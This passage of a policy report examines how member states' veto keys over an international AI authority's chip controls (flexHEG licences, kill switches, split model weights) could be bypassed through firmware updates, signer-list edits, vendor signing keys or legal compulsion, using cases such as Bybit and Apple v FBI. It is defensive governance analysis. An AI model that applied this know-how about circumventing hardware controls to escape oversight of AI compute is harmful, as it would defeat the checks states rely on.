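# How software updates and system redesign can bypass member states' veto keys over an international AI authority

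## Veto keys and the code that checks them

Some proposals for the international control of advanced AI would let a new authority limit what AI chips compute, or switch them off. These chips are the specialised processors on which developers train and run large models. To restrain the authority, member states would hold veto keys, which are private signing keys whose signatures the system requires before it acts or changes its rules. The chips would carry out the authority's instructions only if enough members had signed them. Nobody has built such a system yet. If somebody did, a program on each device would count the signatures, and the veto would depend on that program as much as on the keys.

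### A shutdown order, step by step

Suppose an authority has seven member states, each holding one veto key, and the system requires five signatures. Inspectors report that a data centre is training a larger model than the rules allow, and the authority wants to disable the chips there. Its staff draft a command that names the devices, the action and a serial number that prevents anyone from using the command twice. They send the draft to all seven governments. Five agree, and their officials sign the exact text with their states' keys.

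The authority attaches the five signatures and sends the package to the data centre. Each device there runs checking code, the software or firmware that verifies signatures and determines whether there are enough of them. This code compares each signature with the signer list, a stored list of the public keys it accepts. It discards invalid signatures, counts each state once and reaches five, so the device shuts down its chip. With four signatures, the chip would have kept running. This ordinary route to an action, in which the device checks the members' signatures, is called the command path.

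In practice, the owner of a data centre controls what reaches the devices inside it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner could block any "stop" signal, so the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. A device would work only while it held a recent signed licence, and the authority would disable it by not renewing the licence.

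The number of states needed for a shutdown depends on the mechanism. If every renewal needs five of the seven signatures, three states can switch the chips off by refusing to sign. To keep the original bargain, in which a shutdown takes five states, a renewal must need only three signatures, because five refusals leave two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a licence from any one of a set of major states is enough, so nobody's devices stop working unless all of those states withhold it.

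### Signatures and thresholds

A digital signature uses two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Changing a single character of the message makes the signature invalid, and a forger has no practical way to make a new one without the private key. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key on that exact text. It does not show whether a parliament had approved or whether the official who signed had the authority to do so.

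A k-of-n threshold rule requires at least k of n listed key holders to sign an action. If r of them refuse, n−r remain, and the action fails if n−r is smaller than k. The smallest number of refusals that can block an action is therefore n−k+1. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n−k, but that many refusals still leave exactly k signers, which is enough to approve the action.) Any three states can block an action under a 5-of-7 rule, any four under 4-of-7, and any one under 7-of-7. So a state in a 5-of-7 system has a veto key, but it can block an action only if two other states also refuse to sign.

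Engineers can build a threshold in two ways. The simpler one gives each state a separate key and stores all the public keys on the device, so the device can record who signed. The other is a threshold scheme, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) defines as one in which several parties jointly compute a signature, or another cryptographic operation, while the private key remains divided among them. The device then needs only one public key and receives only one signature. NIST is still collecting candidate schemes for reference and has scheduled a third round of preview talks for September and October 2026. The chip-based proposal below uses the simpler method.

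### What the device trusts

On an AI chip, the code that checks the signatures would normally be firmware, with the signer list and the threshold stored beside it. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) describes firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off.

Manufacturers replace firmware to fix faults, so a device must be able to tell a legitimate version from a forged one. With code signing, the publisher signs the new code, and the device verifies the signature before installing or running it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) extends this requirement to all code that runs on AI chips inside the protected areas where a company keeps its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

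The update authority is the person, company or body whose signature makes devices accept new code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that the manufacturer normally has this role on consumer devices.

Secure boot repeats the check whenever the device starts. Each piece of code verifies the next one before handing over control, and the device will not run firmware that lacks the right signature.

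Rollback protection stops a device from installing old firmware whose signatures are still valid. The device keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects firmware with a lower number, so that nobody can reinstall a release with a known flaw.

The chain of checks starts with the root of trust, a key or circuit fixed in hardware that determines which code a device will run first. Chips on the market already have one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia fuses keys into its H100 AI chip at manufacture and uses them to anchor secure boot.

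Each member state would probably keep its private key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs without revealing them. The US government's FIPS 140 programme certifies such devices at four levels. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products at the highest level. They knew of no public case of one being broken, but could not tell how well the products would resist a state-backed attacker.

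Attestation lets an outsider request a signed report that identifies the code a device is running. A member state can compare this report with the version it approved. The report is only as trustworthy as the hardware and signing key that produced it.

Together these mechanisms create a second way to reach the chip, the update path, through which someone can change the checking code, the signer list or the threshold. In the shutdown example, a command needs signatures from five of the seven states. The system's designers must decide separately whether an update needs the states' signatures too.

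### Three powers that look alike

Holding a key can mean at least three things, and a state that bargains for one of them may come away without the others.

A state may hold a key that the authority needs before it can act. Ansari groups several such proposals together, including schemes in which a large training run starts only after all the required parties have signed, and compares them to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. If a state refuses to sign, the status quo continues, so the run does not start or the shutdown order has no effect.

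A key over rule changes lets a state keep the existing rules in force, whatever their merits, by refusing to approve new ones. A state that held only this kind of key could not stop the authority from switching off its data centre under rules the state had approved years before. If it held only a key over actions, the other members could take that key away by rewriting the rule that required its signature.

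The remaining power is a switch that lets one state stop the whole system. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described an example in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Any one body could halt the hardware everywhere by withholding its signature. Buterin wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Such a switch is nearly the opposite of a veto over shutdowns, because it protects a state that fears AI development going ahead but not one that fears losing its chips.

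A key over rule changes can also serve as a stop switch. If firmware expires unless every key holder signs a replacement, any one of them can let it expire by refusing to sign.

### flexHEG: states as approvers of the rules

The most detailed chip-based proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a tamper-resistant processor attached to AI chips that checks or enforces compliance with agreed rules. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) described certified firmware that carries rules from a multilateral process and that its signers renew through periodic updates. James Petrie, Onni Aarne and two co-authors developed the idea in a three-part series in April 2025 for ARIA, a British government research funding agency.

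In this design, a "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure. It can inspect the data and instructions passing in and out and block a computation that breaks the rules, such as a training run above an agreed size. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the device's secret keys and, in some versions, permanently disables the chip.

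The rules are part of the firmware, so changing a rule means installing an update. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, every update needs signatures from all of a fixed set of approvers, each of which is a state or bloc. Smaller states could share a seat by acting as a bloc. Whoever assembles the device writes the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. This is an n-of-n threshold with a blocking number of one, meaning that any single approver can block an update by refusing to sign.

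Aarne and Petrie favour unanimity because it makes rules hard to pass for any reason other than a shared view of the danger. They acknowledge that no rule can then be stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept, and that each additional approver slows down a process that has to keep pace with AI development.

Aarne and Petrie also consider k-of-n voting, perhaps with more votes for some states than for others. They worry that a large enough majority could collude to adopt a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. A major state that foresaw this would insist on enough votes to block such rules, which would bring the system back to something like approvers. But they think a government might accept being outvoted if it cannot tell whether it will end up in the majority or the minority, because it may then value a system that can restrain any single power,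 including itself.

The approvers' keys cover rules, which normally apply to every device alike. Power over a particular data centre would come from a separate mechanism, the operating licence. Petrie and colleagues would let any one, a majority or all of a set of governments sign that licence. They also describe a milder version of flexHEG that verifies claims about how someone has used a chip but blocks nothing. An authority limited to that version could not switch anything off, so member states would have no shutdowns to veto.

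### Intelsat for AGI: kill switches and divided weights

FlexHEG would police AI projects in many countries, whereas the research organisation Forethought proposes a single international project that would build the most advanced systems itself. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

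Voting power would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train frontier models without the project's permission. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23%, but companies that did so would get no vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone.

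Under the proposal's main text, major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in its appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the treaty wording, the United States and non-founding countries with another 15% of the votes could amend the treaty itself over the objections of all eight other founders.

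The proposal adds two technical safeguards to the voting rules. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought says these are meant to guard against American defection, for instance if the United States took full control of the data centres once AGI existed. Forethought does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone, but a switch that needed Washington's consent would be useless for this purpose.

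The project would also encrypt the model weights, if that proves technically feasible, and give each founder a part. Unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders, or six of nine, so any four could block it. A newsletter version of the same piece, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret so that a set number of parts restores it and any smaller number reveals nothing. This protects the weights only while they are locked, since anyone who keeps a decrypted copy can use it without the other founders.

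In terms of the three powers, the divided weights give the founders a joint say over one action, and the kill switches let them stop the system. No founder would hold a key over rule changes, which depend on votes alone. Forethought concedes that the United States, the strongest member, might not tolerate the kill switches, and offers a weaker variant in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own.

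### Why states would want keys, and how far off they are

Most of these designs stem from distrust of whoever controls the off-switch. Ansari thinks the main objection to remotely disabling chips is political, because it concentrates geopolitical leverage in one place, which many states will find unacceptable. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide regime over computing power would have significant potential for abuse, and they say the most important protection is to have several major states approve the rules. Forethought fears that one country could end up in control of superintelligence and slide into dictatorship. Buterin worries more about favouritism, above all exemptions for armed forces, so the weekly signatures in his scheme would cover every device at once, leaving no practical way to keep one running while the rest stop.

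Proposals for veto keys would require the authority to get member states' permission, which a treaty could also do. The keys are supposed to also prevent it from acting without that permission. Under a treaty alone, a government could ignore a vote and its order would still reach the chips. With veto keys, the device rejects any order that lacks enough signatures, provided that it still runs the code that the members agreed to.

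No authority of this kind exists. Ansari grades 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and places multiparty control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype. Open questions include who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys and what happens when one of them fails to answer in time. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from the day a manufacturer began serious work. Forethought presents its plan as unfinished, and its author has since grown more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable. Evidence of how veto keys withstand pressure therefore has to come from other systems that depend on signing keys.

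## Why a veto lasts only as long as the checking code

If someone replaces the checking code on a chip, a member state can still produce valid signatures with its key, but the chip may no longer require them. The flexHEG proposal is a clear example because it outlines its update check.

### How flexHEG decides whether to accept an update

Petrie and Aarne give short pseudocode (a program written for people to read) for checking whether a guarantee processor should accept new firmware. Its four inputs are the firmware file, the signatures that arrived with it (each labelled with a signer's name), the signer list (which pairs each authorised name with a public key), and the number k.

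The program first computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file. It then checks the signatures one at a time. If the name on a signature is missing from the signer list, or the program has already counted that name, it skips the signature. Otherwise it passes the hash, the signature and the listed public key to a verification function, which returns yes or no. Each yes adds a name to the tally. When the tally reaches k, the program returns "true" and the device accepts the firmware. If the signatures run out first, it returns "false".

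The result depends on the signer list, the number k and the verification function, and new firmware can change all three.

Someone who can edit the signer list can delete a state's key, and the program will then skip that state's valid signature as it would any unlisted signer's. They can also add keys. The program prevents double counting by comparing names, so it cannot detect that two names on the list belong to the same government.

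Changing k, the number of signatures required, does not remove any state's key. If k falls from five to two, all seven states can still sign, but any two of them are enough.

A change to the verification function is the hardest to spot. Suppose a new version reports every signature as valid. An inspector who checked the signer list and the threshold would still find seven correct keys and a threshold of five, but the device would accept five forged signatures.

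Petrie and Aarne intend this flexibility. They say an update could change which parties approve later updates, or how many votes each type of update needs. This is useful because a new member may join, a government may lose its key, or a signature method may become unsafe. But it also means a 5-of-7 rule binds only the next update. If five states approve firmware that requires only two signatures, any two listed signers can approve the update after that. The code that checks shutdown commands would normally be part of the same firmware, so the same update can rewrite it too.

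A threshold signature scheme moves the count off the chip, but the veto still depends on code. The chip checks the signature using a stored public key and a verification function, and an update can replace either.

Another arrangement puts the whole private key in a single HSM, which signs for the group after verifying that enough approvers have agreed. This moves the checking code from thousands of chips into one device, which is convenient because the chips then need to recognise only one ordinary signature. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) classes this arrangement as offering no resistance to one party signing alone. Anyone who gains unauthorised use of the complete key bypasses the approvers, and researchers already know of practical attacks on the software interfaces of HSMs.

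### Counting coalitions instead of keys

A treaty's "five of seven" rule describes one path to an action. Finding out who can actually bring the action about requires looking at all the paths together. The method below is original to this report and does not come from the flexHEG papers. It builds on access structures, an idea from secret sharing, the technique Forethought suggests for dividing model weights.

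*Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) defines an access structure as the set of all groups that can recover a secret. It assumes that these groups are monotone, meaning that a group that can recover the secret can still do so after more people join. *A Monotone Circuit Construction for Individually-Secure Multi-Secret Sharing* (2024) notes that one therefore needs to list only the minimal groups, which are those that could not recover the secret if they lost any member. Every other group that can recover the secret contains at least one minimal group.

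The same bookkeeping works for a device that acts on signatures:

1. Choose an action, such as shutting down the chips in a particular data centre.
2. List every path that leads to it, including commands, firmware updates, edits to the signer list and changes of hardware.
3. For each path, write down the minimal coalitions that can complete it. Include everyone whose cooperation the path needs, whether or not they represent a state.
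4. If a coalition can rewrite a path's rule, count it as able to complete that path, because it can change the rule until its own signatures are enough.
5. Pool the lists. A coalition that appears on any of them is sufficient for the action.

Suppose there are m paths to an action, and let Γᵢ be the set of coalitions able to complete path i. The set of sufficient coalitions is the union Γ = Γ₁ ∪ Γ₂ ∪ … ∪ Γₘ. A state has a veto over the action only if it belongs to every coalition in Γ. A group of states can together block the action only if every coalition in Γ includes at least one of them.

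Step 4 may need repeating. If some officials can rewrite the rule for updates, and updates can rewrite the rule for commands, those officials count as able to issue commands.

Cryptographers sometimes write an access structure as a formula that contains only AND and OR, as *Generalized Secret Sharing using Permutation Ordered Binary System* (2014) describes. In a keyed authority, AND joins the signatures within a coalition and OR joins the paths. Each new path adds another OR, so it can add sufficient coalitions but never remove any. A new path therefore either weakens a member's veto or leaves it unchanged, however strict the path's own rule is.

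### When the vendor signs the firmware

Suppose shutdown commands need approval from five of the seven states, but the chip vendor still authorizes firmware updates. Three of the vendor's officers hold firmware keys, and any two can sign a release.

The command path has 21 minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing five states from seven. The update path adds three, one for each pair of officers. Any two officers could sign firmware that switches off the chips in a named data centre or carries out commands that no state has signed.

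Any two officers can use the update path without a state's consent, so no state has a veto. Any three states could block a shutdown by refusing to sign if the command path were the only route, but with the update path open, the shutdown could go ahead even if all seven refused. Blocking it would take at least three states and two of the officers.

The official rule remains 5-of-7 throughout, and every state has a working key, but in practice either two officers or five states are enough. *Generalized Secret Sharing using Permutation Ordered Binary System* includes a theorem that some access structures do not correspond to any threshold, and this arrangement is one of them. Even weighted votes could not reproduce it. An officer would need at least half of the winning total and a state at least a fifth, so one officer and four states would exceed the winning total, even though together they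 cannot act.

A state that controls its own data centre might refuse to install the firmware. Any coalition acting through an update would then need that state's cooperation. But refusal may only delay the result. Petrie and Aarne describe operating licences that specify a minimum firmware version, so that a chip running anything older stops working. Under such a system, if a state rejected the vendor's update, its chips would stop working when the current licence expired.

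The vendor's nationality also matters, because a member government that can compel two of the officers to sign can shut down any data centre without the other six members. It still has no veto, because five of the others can send a command over its objection.

### When four states can edit the signer list

Now suppose the vendor has no role. Commands again need five of seven keys, but the founders wanted to replace lost keys quickly, so any four states can edit the signer list.

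Under a 5-of-7 rule, four states that want a shutdown are one signature short. They can replace an opponent's key with a second key of their own, under a new name, and then produce five signatures that the device accepts. Deleting their opponents' keys would not work, because the threshold would still be five and only four keys would remain. Any four states can make this replacement, so the minimal coalitions for a shutdown become the 35 possible groups of four, and the number of states needed to block it rises from three to four. Three states that joined expecting to be able to block a shutdown together can no longer do so, although nobody has changed the 5-of-7 rule.

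The general rule is simple when the same n states control both paths. If commands need k signatures and edits need m, the number that really counts for commands is the smaller of the two. For seven states and a 5-of-7 command rule, the results are:

| States needed to edit the signer list | Refusals that block an edit | Refusals that block a command |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
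| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 |

Each reduction in the editing threshold below five makes commands harder to block. Raising the threshold above five keeps the command rule at full strength but lets a smaller group prevent the members from replacing a lost key.

A design with several thresholds can create this problem by accident. Petrie and Aarne suggest that updates to the whole system might need a supermajority, while changes to a parameter file, within a specified range, might need only a smaller majority. This is safe if the file contains something like the permitted size of a training run. If it contains k or the signer list, the smaller majority controls everything the supermajority was meant to protect.

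Even the basic flexHEG arrangement has different approval thresholds for replacing firmware and for extending it. Each firmware version expires after a set period, perhaps three months, and all the approvers must sign its replacement. To keep a disagreement from shutting down every chip, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers, possibly just one, extend the current version. They also describe how this could fail if all the approvers agree to a stricter rule, but one then secretly signs an extension of the old firmware and keeps using it in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists. If one signature is enough for an extension, the minimal coalition for continuing under the old rules is a single state, even though updates require unanimity.

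Members might also weaken a threshold without trickery. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies voting rules that voters can use to replace those same rules. Each voter chooses between the old rule and the proposed one based on which is likely to make future decisions go its way more often. The existing rule determines whether the change passes. Gafni calls a rule self-maintaining if no replacement can pass.

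Suppose votes are weighted and indifferent voters side with the status quo. The only voting rules that survive every shared expectation about future votes are then those whose minimal winning coalitions have at most two members. Both a 5-of-7 rule and unanimity among seven fail this test, because under some expectations enough members would vote to replace them. Voters in this basic model look only one step ahead, whereas a government might reject an attractive change because it feared the next one. The result therefore gives reason to expect pressure on thresholds, but it does not show that they will collapse.

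Gafni also doubts that a separate, stricter rule for changing the voting rule gives much protection. Ordinary votes usually cover budgets, appointments and emergencies, and a coalition that controls these can make the stricter rule ineffective. For example, an authority might require all seven states to approve an edit to the signer list but let five appoint the head of the office that builds the firmware. If that office can add code that the states do not examine, the five could change the signer list through the firmware, which the voting rules do not mention as a way to change it.

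### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without breaking or copying any signing keys. They got the key holders to approve a change to the program that checked their signatures.

Bybit kept the money in a Safe wallet, a widely used program on the Ethereum blockchain that carries out an instruction only when enough listed key holders have signed it. Bybit's wallet required three signatures. BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) explains that such a wallet consists of two contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. The proxy contract holds the funds, the signature threshold and the address of the implementation contract, which contains the working code, including the part that verifies signatures. When the proxy receives an instruction, it runs whatever code is at that address, using the proxy's own stored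 data.

This split lets the owners adopt new code by changing only the address, without moving their money. But if three signers approved, the wallet could also run code from other contracts on the proxy's stored data, and that code could overwrite the address.

The attackers first compromised the computer of a developer at Safe and used it to alter the web page where customers prepared and signed instructions. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the altered page worked normally except when Bybit was about to move money from this wallet. On 21 February, Bybit's signers opened what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the page sent a different instruction to their signing devices. The devices would have displayed something different from the page, but as raw data that was easy to misread, and three signers approved the instruction.

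The wallet then worked as designed. The implementation contract found three valid signatures and carried out the instruction, which replaced the stored address with that of a contract the attackers controlled. From then on, the proxy ran the attackers' code, which did not check signatures. Five more transactions emptied the wallet of its assets, including 401,347 ether, Ethereum's currency. Rivas and colleagues attribute the theft to Lazarus, a group backed by North Korea.

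Bybit's wallet used the same threshold for spending money and for replacing the code that protected it. Each ordinary transfer needed three signatures, but once three signatures had approved a replacement of the implementation contract, later transfers needed none. The wallet had no separate update path for the signers to guard, because any instruction they approved could update the code. Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit used the wallet mostly for plain transfers, and they argue that a simpler contract, limited to transfers, might have avoided the theft.

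The case also adds Safe to the list of coalitions. Safe held none of Bybit's keys, but whoever controlled its web page could determine what the signers saw and so obtain their signatures. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* groups the theft with earlier losses at WazirX ($230 million) and Radiant Capital ($50 million), where attackers also targeted people and procedures instead of flaws in the contracts.

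An AI authority could avoid some of Bybit's weaknesses. Seven governments could each decode a proposed instruction with their own software, so one altered web page would not deceive them all. Firmware also has to reach chips in many data centres, whereas a single transaction replaced Bybit's signature check. But replacing the implementation contract would have had the same effect if three key holders had done it knowingly. Any others would have kept their keys but lost their say over the money.

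### Constitutions that protect everything except the protection

Lawyers and philosophers studied the same structure long before anyone put it into software. Most constitutions contain a clause that sets out how to amend them, and it is not obvious whether that clause can amend itself.

In a 1969 article in *Mind*, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that an amending clause cannot be used to amend itself. Suber (1990) reconstructs the argument at length in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*. Suppose the existing clause makes an amendment valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it. The states use this procedure to adopt a new clause, under which an amendment is valid if and only if it meets a different condition. The new clause gets its authority from the old one, so the reasoning starts from the premise that only the old condition counts and ends with the contradictory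 conclusion that only the new one does. Ross inferred that such an amendment is invalid, which would make the highest amending clause in a legal system unchangeable.

One reply is that the two clauses were never in force at the same time. Ross would answer that the new clause still gets its authority from the old one, so the reasoning that makes it law remains contradictory. Suber accepts the contradiction but rejects the legal conclusion Ross draws from it. On this view, law is whatever a society's institutions accept as law, even if it involves a logical contradiction. Forty-seven American states have amended their own amending clauses, and no court has struck down any of these changes.

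Ross's argument that a rule cannot authorise its own abolition has even less force for firmware. The old code checks the signatures on the new code and then hands over control. After that, the device runs the new code, whether or not its rules are consistent with the old ones. A state that relied on Ross's argument to keep its veto would therefore get no protection from the hardware.

A closer parallel to veto keys is a clause that protects other provisions but not itself. Under Article V of the United States Constitution, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, which appears to give each state a veto. But Suber points out that no other clause protects this rule from amendment. Three-quarters of the states, with Congress, might therefore repeal the rule by ordinary amendment, and then take away one state's equal vote by a second.

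A constitutional amendment needs ratification by 38 of the 50 states, so any 13 can block it. If the two-step repeal is lawful, a state needs 12 others to join it in blocking an amendment that would let its Senate seats be reduced without its consent. The founders of an AI authority would create the same situation if they required a member's consent to remove its key but let any five of the seven members change the code containing that requirement.

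The legality of the repeal is debatable. Suber reports that most commentators read the clause as protecting itself by implication, since it would otherwise be nearly pointless. A court could adopt that reading, but a verification function carries out only the rules written into it. Members of a keyed authority would therefore have to state every protection explicitly, including protection for the protective clause itself. Company charters often do this. An article that requires a supermajority for certain changes usually requires the same supermajority to change the article itself.

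New Mexico's constitution shows how an indirect change can bypass the protection on a clause. One section of its amending article forbids any change to another section except by a constitutional convention. In 1964, voters approved an amendment on a different subject, which listed the business the legislature could consider in even-numbered years. The list left out constitutional amendments. According to one state attorney general, this altered the protected section by implication, without a convention. A successor disagreed, arguing that the section had always had the narrower meaning. Suber suggests that the change may have survived partly because few people noticed or cared. A firmware release described as a performance fix could similarly affect a signer list, and it would take effect regardless of any attorney general's opinion.

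### Does the argument prove too much?

If everyone who could rewrite a rule counts as able to break it, perhaps no veto has ever existed. A manufacturer could ship altered chips, and an army could seize a data centre. Suber similarly concedes that no legal rule is absolutely unchangeable, because revolution is always possible. On this reading, every safeguard would fail the coalition analysis equally, and a state would have no reason to prefer a 5-of-7 rule to no rule.

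Removing the update path would not answer the objection. Petrie and Aarne consider building some limits into the device permanently, so that no later update could override them. They warn that if such a limit had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation. Anyone who found the flaw would then have a way around the limit that the members could not close.

The list of coalitions shows only who could complete a path. It leaves out how much the attempt would cost, how long it would take and who would notice, and paths differ enormously on these points. At Bybit, attackers who had compromised one developer's computer needed only three mistaken approvals, and the new code took effect in a single transaction.

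New Mexico's protected clause was just as vulnerable on paper. The state's attorney general ruled in 1970 that an ordinary amendment could repeal the section protecting it. Supporters of repeal tried in 1965, 1970 and 1971, and failed each time. They had to win a public vote, and everyone could see what they were proposing.

The same difference would matter to the three states that lose their blocking power when four others can edit the signer list. If the edit takes effect overnight and in secret, they learn of it when the chips stop. Requiring 60 days' public notice before it takes effect would give them time to bargain, appeal to other governments or leave the agreement, even though the same coalitions could still make the edit. BlockSec recommends such a delay for changes to a wallet's code, along with a second confirmation or an independent guardian.

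A signature threshold can also help by forcing an opponent to use slower methods. Aarne and Petrie expect that evading flexHEG by physically tampering with chips would be slow, limited in scale and labour-intensive, whereas a flaw in the software or firmware could let a state compromise many devices very quickly. If updates as well as commands require the members' signatures, a state that wants to escape the rules may have to open the chips one at a time, while inspectors and foreign intelligence services look for signs of tampering.

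## Who controls software updates, and how that control is captured or used

In the earlier example, two officers of a chip vendor could override seven governments by signing new firmware. But other people write the code, assemble the file that the officers sign, and deliver it to the data centres. Control over any of these steps can be enough to change what a chip runs.

### From source code to chip

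Firmware starts as source code, the text that programmers write and can read. The vendor keeps it in a shared repository, where a second programmer usually has to approve each change. The people who approve changes and the administrators who choose them hold the power at this stage. A hostile change is still readable here, but on a proprietary chip only the vendor's staff can read it.

A build system, which is a group of computers, then uses a program called a compiler to translate the vendor's source code into a file of machine instructions, adding libraries that other companies or volunteers maintain. The system's administrators can alter the resulting file, and so can whoever supplies the compiler or a library. Signers approve this file rather than the source code itself, even though hardly anyone reads it.

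The vendor normally keeps its signing key in a hardware security module (HSM). A signing service sends each update file to the HSM, which returns a signature. The HSM signs any file that arrives with the right approvals, so the officers who approve releases share control of this step with the engineers who run the service. Someone who can slip a file into the queue with those approvals can get it signed without stealing the key.

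The vendor then distributes the release to server makers and data-centre operators, who download, test and install it. Any of them can delay it. The vendor can also send different releases to different customers, all with valid signatures. Since AI chips have individual identities, the vendor could write a release that runs only in one country's data centres, and customers elsewhere might never see a copy.

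The device checks an update's signature against a key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. An AI board usually carries components from several manufacturers, each with its own firmware. Petrie and Aarne see this as an advantage, because someone who wanted to add flexHEG functions through firmware might need help from only one component's maker, and not from the main chip designer. It is also a risk for a member state, because the maker of the network controller or the management controller can also authorize updates to its own component, and that component may handle the data that the checking code inspects.

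If a treaty required the states to sign updates, they would use their keys at the signing step. The vendor would still run the earlier steps, and it must follow the law of its home state. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, is American. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned it to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. Even if that was true, a later firmware release could change the chips. A state that bought from Huawei would have the same problem under Chinese law.

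### Legal compulsion: Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work. The FBI had a search warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, the county government, but it didn't have the passcode. The phone imposed growing delays between wrong guesses and might erase its data after the tenth.

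On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone by providing a signed software file. The file would stop the phone from erasing itself, let the FBI enter passcode guesses electronically and add no delays between them. It would contain the phone's unique identifier so that it worked on no other device, and it would run from temporary memory, leaving the installed operating system unchanged.

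The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed, as government lawyers noted in a footnote to a filing in March. They wrote that they had not demanded Apple's source code and signing key because they thought Apple would find that less palatable, but they offered handing them over as an alternative that would take less of its programmers' time.

Apple asked the court to cancel the order. The judge had relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. Apple argued that the Act could not force a company to write software that weakened its own product, especially as Congress had chosen not to impose such a duty. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued that computer code is speech, so an order to write code violated the First Amendment.

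Apple's other main worry was that other prosecutors and foreign governments would ask for the same thing if the order stood. The government replied that it wanted help with one phone, and that Apple could keep the file on its own premises and destroy it afterwards. It cited a 1977 Supreme Court decision that had made a telephone company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled. But Apple's prediction was plausible, since the Manhattan district attorney said the same month that the office held about 175 iPhones it could not open.

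No court resolved the dispute. On 21 March, the day before a hearing, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data, and the judge cancelled the order. Another magistrate judge, in New York, had refused a similar request in a drug case. Neither the Supreme Court nor Congress has settled whether an American court can make a company write and sign code.

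Some other countries have more explicit laws. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers serve a notice that requires a company to maintain a technical capability, and the company may not reveal the notice. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option for cloud storage from British users in February 2025, after newspapers reported that it had received such a notice. Australia's 2018 law grants similar powers but forbids notices that would create a "systemic weakness".

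In 2023 the English High Court also ordered a software company to move property without its holder's key. According to the law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), thieves had placed cryptocurrency from a $320 million theft in Oasis, a financial application, and the court ordered the company behind it to take the assets back using a known flaw in the application's code. The firm also describes *Tulip Trading*, in which a claimant argued that Bitcoin's developers had a legal duty to help recover inaccessible coins. The Court of Appeal decided only that the claim should go to trial, but it treated the developers' degree of control over the code as the central question. On that reasoning, a vendor with sole control over firmware would be an easier target for a court order than a loose group of volunteers.

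In the Apple order, the government presented the phone's identifier as a safeguard because it confined the weakened software to one device. On AI chips, the same technique would let a vendor's home state aim an update at a single rival's data centre. The order also needed only one company's signature. If firmware needed signatures from foreign governments as well, an American judge could compel the vendor but not those governments. The vendor could still receive a secret order to write a subtle flaw into the next ordinary release, and the foreign signers would have to rely on their own engineers to find it.

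### Infiltration: SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, software that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Between March and June 2020 it published Orion updates that contained a hidden entrance for intruders. Up to 18,000 customers installed one. The intruders picked a much smaller group for further spying. In February 2021 the White House put that group at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The United States later attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

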